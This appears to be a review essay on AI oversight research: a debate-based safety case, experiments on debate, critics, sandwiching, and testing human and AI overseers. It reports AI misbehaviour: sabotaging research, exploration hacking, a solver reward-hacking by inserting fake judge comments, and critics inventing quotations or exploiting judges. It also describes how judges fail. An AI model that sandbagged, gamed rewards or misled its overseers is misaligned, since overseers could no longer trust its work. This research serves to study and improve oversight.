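A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what one would have to establish for an AI that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developers would train the AI through debate and would have to defend four claims:

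- Training has taught the AI to debate nearly as well as possible.
- An AI that debates this well gives correct answers except in a small share of cases.
- That share stays small while the company uses the AI.
- The remaining mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm.

The AI could undermine the first claim by *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding certain strong arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. One idea is to keep training Bob against an unchanged Alice. If Alice's score hardly falls, that is some evidence the AI wasn't holding back.

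The second claim depends on good human judgement and on a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, which in prover-estimator debate requires the arguments to be stable. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in judgement to even out over training and worry mainly about systematic ones, such as shared biases. The later result by Lechner and colleagues is a reason to worry about occasional errors as well. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so a word could change meaning between two parts of an argument without any judge seeing both.

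Correct answers might not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that honest debaters who follow every rule can still pass on undesirable information in what they write.

To support the third claim, the company would keep using debate to check the AI's answers and actions while it works, and keep retraining it. This makes the fourth claim essential, since retraining corrects a mistake only after the AI has made it. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining mistake could be as harmful as possible. The company would therefore run the AI in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, take out a research paper and reset everything. It would use the paper only if it passed several separate debates.

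Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind. Even a complete argument would apply only where a few mistakes are tolerable, so it would not justify relying on an AI's advice about a single irreversible decision.

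## What experiments on critique and debate have found

A safety case based on debate needs evidence that real judges tend to side with the honest debater, and the first experiments found none. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text tried to write convincing explanations for one right and one wrong answer to a question about it. Other people, who had not read the whole text, answered no more accurately with these explanations than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either.

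Results improved when debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after two people debated and 74% of the time after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. When AIs argued instead of people, judges did about equally well after debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). The AIs quoted less than half as much of the story as the people did and often repeated themselves. They were much worse at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy look safer than it would be with a skilled liar. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which also hid the text from the judges, stronger AI debaters did help weaker judges.

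*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI models in every role and tested more kinds of task. Debate did better than letting the judge answer alone when the judge couldn't see the source text, but results were mixed when the judge could. This makes sense, because a judge who can't see a story learns something from any quotation, even in a bad debate. Someone overseeing a superhuman design usually has the whole design but can't understand it, so the experiments without hidden text are closer to that situation.

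Early work on critics was more encouraging. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), AI critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and code, but the critics also reported flaws that weren't there (Saunders and colleagues, 2022; McAleese and colleagues, 2024). Larger models were better critics, but their work was also harder to criticise.

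### What to compare debate with

Debate experiments can produce different results because they compare debate with different baselines. Researchers often tell the consultant, a single AI that argues for one answer, which answer to defend, and assign the wrong one half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would then be right 50% of the time. If the consultant instead chose its own answer and was right 80% of the time, the same judge would also be right 80% of the time, and debate would have much less room to do better.

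When Kenton and colleagues assigned the consultant's answer at random, debate beat consultancy on every task. When they let the AIs choose which answer to defend, wrong answers still convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy. Random assignment is a sensible way to test what happens if an AI tries to mislead, but it exaggerates how much debate would improve on consultancy with an AI that usually tries to be right.

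*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides evidence that people need protection from a single persuasive AI. In the conversations studied, AIs were as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths if the person started out unsure. They were less persuasive when arguing for falsehoods only if the person was already confident of the truth. But confidence was a poor safeguard, because 45% of the initial answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

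### People judging debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. The researchers asked 507 people about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, without using any hidden text. One question was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or focused on exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

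In the basic debate condition, each person picked one of two statements and then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The person then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI consultant, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group's low starting score makes this result look stronger than it is. Guessing gives 50% on average, so people who had guessed badly would tend to improve on a second guess without learning anything. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 80 to 90 people in each group.

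Other data from the study give better support. Some participants read a debate before discussing it with each other. When Carro and colleagues pooled these participants' pre-discussion answers with those of the first group, 61.3% were right. With about 200 people, that is clearly better than guessing. Answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. An overseer could act on confident verdicts and leave the rest undecided, but a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

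To test whether people learned anything beyond the statement under debate, a further group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% beforehand, but this gain was not statistically significant. Their final score was almost the same as in the basic debate, so the benefit may carry over, but the margin of error on the difference between the two scores runs from −15 to +13 points.

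#### Voting and discussion

Combining several people's verdicts gave the best results. In weighted voting, where confident people's votes count for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With ordinary voting, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. These figures come from regrouping the same participants, so they are not independent confirmation that debate works.

Voting itself accounts for some of this large gain. If three people judge independently and each is right 61% of the time, the majority is right 66% of the time, close to what the groups achieved after the debate. But voting makes a group less accurate than its members when they are right less than half the time. Slightly under half of the individuals were right before the debate, so voting lowered the starting score as well as raising the final one.

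Talking in small groups after reading the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. If an overseer has several judges, it seems better to collect their verdicts separately than to ask them to decide together.

#### Winning without being right

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could change a judge's verdict in a debate. They had AIs write 68 debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: framing the case early so that the judge would stick to that view, arguing with logical fallacies, adding jargon, or simply writing more. The true side used the device in half of these debates and the false side in the other half. Each of 369 people read one debate, without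 the original story, and judged which suspect was guilty.

On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The researchers define this shift as

$$\Delta = \tfrac12\big[P(\text{choose A} \mid \text{A uses a device}) - P(\text{choose A} \mid \text{B uses a device})\big]$$

so taking the device from one debater and giving it to the other would change A's share of the verdicts by about 17 points. Each of the four devices seemed to have an effect of between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

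The researchers rewrote any manipulated debate that failed to sway at least one of six AI judges, so the same devices would probably matter less in an ordinary debate. But selecting debates this way is fairly realistic, because training would also select whatever sways the judge. The experiment can't show whether AIs would learn these devices in training, since the researchers told them which to use.

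Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. However, the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the difference may have arisen because the second pair of stories was harder.

The average of those two figures is about 52%, barely better than guessing, even though the debaters could draw on a story that the judge hadn't read. Such access evidently doesn't guarantee that debate will help. These stories were puzzles written to be hard, and the researchers picked the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty.

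The 30% of people who worked out which side was using a device chose that side 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Perhaps judges should be told to look for such evidence, although it may have been more obvious in the easier stories.

### Models judging debates

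Human judges are too slow and expensive to score millions of outputs in training, so the judge will often be another AI. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several models to judge, and the results varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which might be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The larger models already knew most of the answers, so there were few mistakes for debate to correct and many correct beliefs for the false side to attack. To make the models more like the human participants, the researchers instructed some of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's score then fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps its false belief may be obeying its instructions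 rather than failing to understand the argument.

When copies of one model had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three copies that didn't have to agree, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 17.7% of the time. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models.

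#### When a critic helps a weaker model

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions that predict whether a model judge will benefit from debate. A strong model answered a programming problem or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. In debate, a second copy of the model stated whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the first copy explained its answer and there was no critic. Neither copy had to defend an answer it judged to be wrong.

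The researchers also reviewed a selection of the judges' correct verdicts, to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself and not just summarised what the other models wrote. The accuracy figures below come from the discussion of their follow-up, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*:

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in accuracy with a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
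|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +10.8 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +10.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +7.6 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.3 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | +0.6 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes in accuracy could be due to chance. In the three pairings where accuracy rose, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking after reading the critique. Because the two conditions were either both present or both absent in every pairing, these five pairings can't show whether both are necessary for a gain.

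Where debate helped, it mainly reduced wrong acceptances, by 7 to 10 points, without increasing wrong rejections. Reducing wrong acceptances is more valuable in training because they tend to do more damage than wrong rejections.

The original paper scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge who accepts every answer scores low. If 60% of answers are right, that judge is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375. A commenter on the follow-up objected that macro-F1 could favour debate merely because debate makes judges less agreeable. Elasky and colleagues replied with the plain accuracies in the table, which also rose for the same three pairings.

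The follow-up gives less reason to believe that judges check the critic's claims. The stronger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right, but 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers suspect that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping". A judge that did this would be only as reliable as its critic, and would offer no defence against a deliberately misleading one.

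The experiments also included mathematics problems, where the apparent benefit of debate again depended on what it was compared with. The gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.746 with debate, 0.682 when the first model kept arguing for its answer unopposed, and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. For this judge, debate undid almost all the harm of hearing a one-sided case, but it was no better than hearing no arguments.

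### Whether a critique is easier to judge than an answer

Critics are useful only if judging a critique is easier than judging the work itself. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), using 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. At the first stage, participants answered directly. At the second, they read two other people's answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the third, they also read and criticised two critiques, and answered again.

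Accuracy rose at each stage. In mathematics, for example, it went from 66.3% to 82.5% and then 90.6%. But people at the later stages had more of other people's work to learn from, so some improvement was inevitable. A fairer test compares the third stage with a majority vote that takes about as much total work:

| Task | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
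| English reading | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Reasoning about figures | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service test | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Each task had 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 percentage points. Mathematics was the only task where criticising critiques beat a vote among critiques by more than two questions. People usually finished faster and felt more confident at the third stage, but the evidence that they judged better for the same effort is weak.

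The researchers then had the same people judge an AI that was better than they were. On hard mathematics questions, people alone scored 43.8% and the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.3%. After reading two of the model's answers, people scored 68.8%, higher than the model. This is good evidence that weaker judges can improve on a stronger system's work. Adding the model's critiques of its answers raised people's score only to 70.3%, and adding its critiques of those critiques lowered it to 65.6%. On an English test for language students, people's scores at these three stages were 67.2%, 64.1% and 71.9%, so adding levels of critique did not steadily improve their judgments.

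Wen and colleagues removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, its two answers would often have disagreed, and a judge can infer from a disagreement that something is wrong. A judge would get no such warning from a superhuman system that made the same mistake every time.

Models benefited much less from criticising critiques than people did. When Qwen2.5-14B read one right and one wrong answer, its critique gave the right answer 55.5% of the time, hardly better than choosing at random. When both answers were wrong, its critique was right 1.1% of the time. McAleese and colleagues had trained their critic for the task, and general-purpose models may need similar training.

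### Training with a critic

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI, but most of the experiments above tested debaters that had not been trained to win debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an early exception, in which training models to win debates against copies of themselves made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

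Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right. They did not train the judge during the experiment. In the baseline, the solver (Alice) wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. Alice's reward $r$ was the share of votes in her favour. In debate, the same model also played a critic (Bob), who argued against the solution before the vote and received a reward of $1-r$. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

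Without Bob, Alice's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while her rewards kept rising. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or from Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's responses also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

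At its best, the baseline reached 72.6% accuracy and debate reached 74.7%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The performance gap recovered was therefore

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

The improvement was only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, and they seem right, because their comparison stops the baseline at its peak, which nobody could identify without the correct answers. A company training a model to do research would probably continue past the peak without noticing.

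To keep debate training stable, the researchers used a quarter of the normal learning rate, and only half of the training data went to improving Alice's solutions. Slower learning might explain part of the stability by delaying the reward hacking, but it's less clear how it would also produce a higher peak.

#### Keeping the critic from exploiting the judge

Adding Bob created a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew very long, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players.

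The researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions but rewarded him for persuading the judge that Alice was wrong. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, and also quibbled about the wording of problems. When the researchers trained him separately and rewarded him for classifying solutions correctly, he learned to do it well. He improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, so convincing a weaker judge that a solution is wrong is evidently a different skill from recognising the error oneself.

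In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the exploitation grew worse. Their critic learned to attack solutions harshly whether or not they were right, and the judge increasingly believed it. Kenton and colleagues point to a difference in the tasks. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, so they had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement. This may also have affected the critic, because if nearly all solutions are correct, a critic rewarded for rejection has few real errors to report and can win only by misleading the judge.

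The two experiments' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Kenton and colleagues' critic also took over when there was no limit on how much it could write, and the solver's accuracy improved in both experiments.

A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. The strength of the training signal is $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers and $\rho^-$ is the rate at which it rejects right ones. For example, a judge working alone might accept 40% of wrong answers and reject 5% of right ones, so $J = 0.55$. A harsh critic might reduce wrong acceptances to 5% but raise wrong rejections to 50%, giving $J = 0.45$. Rewards would still favour correct answers almost as strongly as before, which would be tolerable for training the solver. It would be much worse for an overseer who relied on the same judge to decide which outputs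 to use, because the judge would reject half of the genuine improvements.

#### Whether the critic needs training

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each of 28 problems, it had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results, and the researchers calculated what would happen if each debater picked its most successful attempts.

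Choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy on programming problems. Adding an ordinary critic fixed this, but choosing the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further benefit. In preliminary runs, however, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic.

The amount of optimisation probably explains much of this disagreement. Picking the best of 10 or 20 attempts can find only tricks the model already uses occasionally. Long training can turn a rare trick, such as impersonating the judge, into one the model uses almost every time. Alice could also gradually learn what a fixed critic fails to notice. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that training the critic might start to matter under stronger optimisation. Its small sample could also have missed a modest benefit.

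#### When a reply to the critic helps

The experiments also gave conflicting results on whether it helps to let the first AI answer its critic. Elasky and colleagues found that, in cases where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict after a single critique as after a full debate 94–99% of the time, so the replies mostly wasted computing power. Kenton and colleagues saw no advantage from a reply with their normal judge. But when they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, a reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and the first AI more accurate. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, replies improved results on programs and puzzles but worsened them on Lean proofs.

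A reply is most useful when the critic may be bluffing and the judge can't tell. Elasky and colleagues' critics were not trained to win and were free to agree with the answer. Their mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers, so there was seldom a false accusation to answer. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a weakened judge, the critic, Bob, learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution and to claim falsely that she had misread the problem. The judge was easily swayed without a reply from Alice.

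This suggests that a single critique may be enough for today's untrained critics, but longer debates should matter more if critics learn to win and judges fall further behind. The replies in that experiment were poor examples of honest argument, however. Alice used bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob, even as the judge paid closer attention to the mathematics.

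## Testing the overseer on cases with known answers

Researchers in the debate experiments already knew the answers, so they could count the judges' mistakes. A company can test its own overseers the same way, by giving them AI outputs it knows to be right or wrong without telling them which are which. It can then see how well they do before relying on them where nobody knows the answer.

### Why accuracy is not enough

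Suppose an AI has answered 1,000 questions, and 900 of its answers are right. An overseer who accepts everything judges 90% of the answers correctly and catches no errors. A more careful overseer rejects 60 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 60 of the 900 right ones. This overseer makes 100 mistakes too, so the two have the same accuracy:

| | Accepts everything | Rejects 120 answers |
|---|---|---|
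| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong-acceptance rate | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong-rejection rate | 0% | 6.7% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 90% | 95.5% |

If a wrong acceptance does $c$ times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the first overseer's mistakes do a total harm of $100c$ and the second's do $40c + 60$. The second, more careful overseer is therefore better whenever $c$ is above 1. The first overseer would be useless for training, because a system that always gets full marks has nothing to learn from.

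A report on an overseer should give both error rates, the share of test answers that were right, the score for accepting every answer, and the number of flawed answers in the test. The last number matters because an overseer who catches all of 20 flaws could still be missing 14% of such flaws in general. An overseer with that miss rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). It would take about 300 flaws without a miss to lower the 14% to 1%.

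### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a fuller test in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The test, known as *sandwiching*, uses a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people supervise the model without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end.

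One of Cotra's examples is medical advice. A language model was trained on more medical research than any doctor could read, along with much outdated and mistaken writing. People with no medical training try to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting doctors or medical books. When they think they have succeeded, doctors check the advice. If it is bad, the researchers change the method of supervision and try again. They hope to find a method that works the first time on a new task, so that people could use it where no expert is available to check.

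Bowman and colleagues ran the first trial in 2022, a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model but not retrain it. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. The other answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each, too little time to read the whole story.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
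|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat both the model and their own unaided scores by a wide margin, an encouraging result at the time. But each group had only five people, and the researchers excluded the best person from each because those two outscored the model on their own. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. An overseer of superhuman work would have to judge which ways work without seeing the correct answers.

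The participants were sometimes confidently wrong. When the researchers combined their exam answers by a weighted vote, the votes with the highest possible confidence, 99%, were right 81% of the time.

Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, non-experts guide a model as it writes the requirements for a piece of software, and an expert who took no part in the writing scores the document.

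### When people know things the model doesn't

A person and a model together can beat either one alone even if the person spots none of the model's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that this happened in the 2022 trial, where people may have answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Each exam question had four options, so if people knew a share $k$ of the answers and guessed the others, their unaided score would be $k + (1-k)/4$. A score of 57.2% gives $k \approx 0.43$. If they had then taken the model's answer to everything else, and the model was right on 57.2% of those questions, they would have scored

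$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 75.6\%$$

The actual figure was 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that people know exactly what they know and that the model is equally accurate on the questions they know and the ones they don't. But it shows that the whole gain could have come from combining what the people knew with what the model knew. The gain would disappear with a model that knew everything its overseers knew.

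The transcripts offer some support for the idea that cross-examining the model wasn't what made people succeed. The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), reports that people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer to an exam question and 5.6 before a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. However, people probably asked more about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if asking helped.

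The explanation doesn't work for the reading task. Nobody could have known the stories in advance, and the transcripts show no link there between conversation length and success. People could check what the model told them by asking it for a quotation and then finding it in the text.

### Confidence that rises when the answer is wrong

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, so a person who always accepted them would also score 75%.

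In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, chatted with GPT-3.5, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, which was still lower than they would have scored by accepting the AI's answers. The half who had also read AI-written arguments for both options before the chat scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others.

The arguments made a clearer difference when the AI was wrong. In those cases, people who had read both sides were significantly more accurate, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. If the effect is real, it can be easy to miss in overall accuracy when an AI is usually right.

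Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI had changed its mind and argued for the right answer. In 40, the person had either caught the AI contradicting itself, which an AI that made consistent mistakes wouldn't do, or pieced the answer together from what it said.

#### Twenty minutes of research

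The second experiment gave people a much better chance. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, a participant

1. estimated how likely each option was to be right,
2. read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again,
3. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

The instructions said that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half the participants also received six AI-written questions to guide their research, but these didn't help. Participants with the questions scored 73%, and those without them scored 74%.

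After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so the research was somewhat informative. One participant who found nothing disputing a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

Finding nothing against an answer is a reason to trust it slightly more. If 20 minutes of research exposed a wrong answer 20% of the time, a search that found nothing would justify raising one's confidence from 75% to

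$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.8} \approx 79\%$$

But the searches that exposed a wrong answer should have lowered confidence sharply, and if participants had weighed the evidence correctly, these falls would have outweighed the small rises. Confidence instead rose on average, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to evidence that agreed with the AI. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

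Poor guidance made it harder for people to find the mistakes. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. In the first wave of 67 people, those who received the suggestions did slightly worse than those who didn't. The difference disappeared in a smaller second wave, in which the researchers paid a bonus for right answers, but confidence in wrong answers rose in both waves.

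Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two got 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others got 50% and 58%. The AI's answers seem to have pulled scores towards 75%, helping the weakest researchers and holding back the best. This is only weak evidence, because there were just ten people and they were not randomly assigned, but a company could easily test it by having some overseers judge a question before they see the AI's answer.

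These participants were laypeople using simple methods, so we can infer little from the results about experts or full debates. But the results are good evidence that an overseer's confidence and effort can be poor guides to whether an answer is right. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar result for 36 people supervising AI agents that wrote code. These supervisors ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied widely.

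### Noticing a flaw and naming it

An overseer that only has to judge whether a solution is correct can get credit for a lucky guess. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with five datasets of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts confirmed that the correct solutions are sound and described the errors in most of the flawed ones. Researchers can use these descriptions to check whether an overseer rejected a solution for the right reason.

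Detecting that a solution is flawed and identifying the error are different skills. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, but worse at identifying the error. An overseer who can't identify the error may be relying on a surface clue, such as clumsy style, that a more capable system wouldn't leave.

The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reason. The best model found the flaw in 40% of these arguments, and human experts found it in 26%. On difficult medical questions, the best model named the error in 80% of the flawed solutions, and a single clinician did so in 34%. Several clinicians had worked on the reference answers, so a panel might have done better than one person.

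Overseers who notice a flaw may still fail to act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts how much they agreed with each assessment. The experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct assessment 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet they rarely revised their own ratings of the videos. A test should therefore record the overseer's final decision as well as any doubts.

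### Combining human and AI ratings

Once a company knows where its human and AI overseers each go wrong, it can divide the work between them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers. Carefully collected labels marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common judgement, and its confidence was the share of judgements that agreed with that verdict.

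The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI produced an overall accuracy of

$$\frac{1638 \times 0.924 + 280 \times 0.713}{1918} \approx 89.3\%$$

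The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly exaggerated, though other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

They then tried nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the AI was right, and significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only its search results and the passages it had selected worked better, raising people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right without lowering it when the verdict was wrong. With this help, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

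In a later round, the same pool of people had become much better at the task, and the selected passages no longer affected their accuracy. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence now lowered it. A company would have to keep testing its overseers, because help that works for beginners may make them less accurate after some practice.

Dividing the work by confidence also leaves the AI's most confident mistakes uncorrected. Based on the published figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences it was confident about, which no person reviewed. An AI trying to mislead its overseers would presumably be confident too. A company could have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts to estimate how many are wrong.

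### As the capability gap grows

Overseers who do well against one AI may do badly against a stronger one. Engels treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable opponent, and gives each model chess-style Elo ratings, one for its general ability and one for how well it plays each role. Engels assumes that skill in a role stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off when there is nothing left to gain.

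In the debate version, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third judged without seeing any source text. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. These results may be less encouraging for oversight than they look. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

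Engels also uses the ratings to estimate what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of success for $n$ steps is

$$p_{\text{win}} = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the overseer's chance of winning at step $j$. Smaller steps are each easier to win, but there are more of them to lose.

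With the best number of steps, debate's estimated success rate was 51.7% when the final AI was 400 points stronger than the first overseer. In a direct contest, a 400-point lead means an expected score of 91%. A judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time, so debate hardly helped at this gap, and the estimates approach 50% as the gap widens. Engels tested only single steps and calculated the rest from fitted lines. The exact figure is less important than the fact that a success rate measured at one gap can't be applied to a larger one.

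### When the reference answer is wrong

All these tests assume that the answer key is right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, which specialists supplied along with the solutions. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50.

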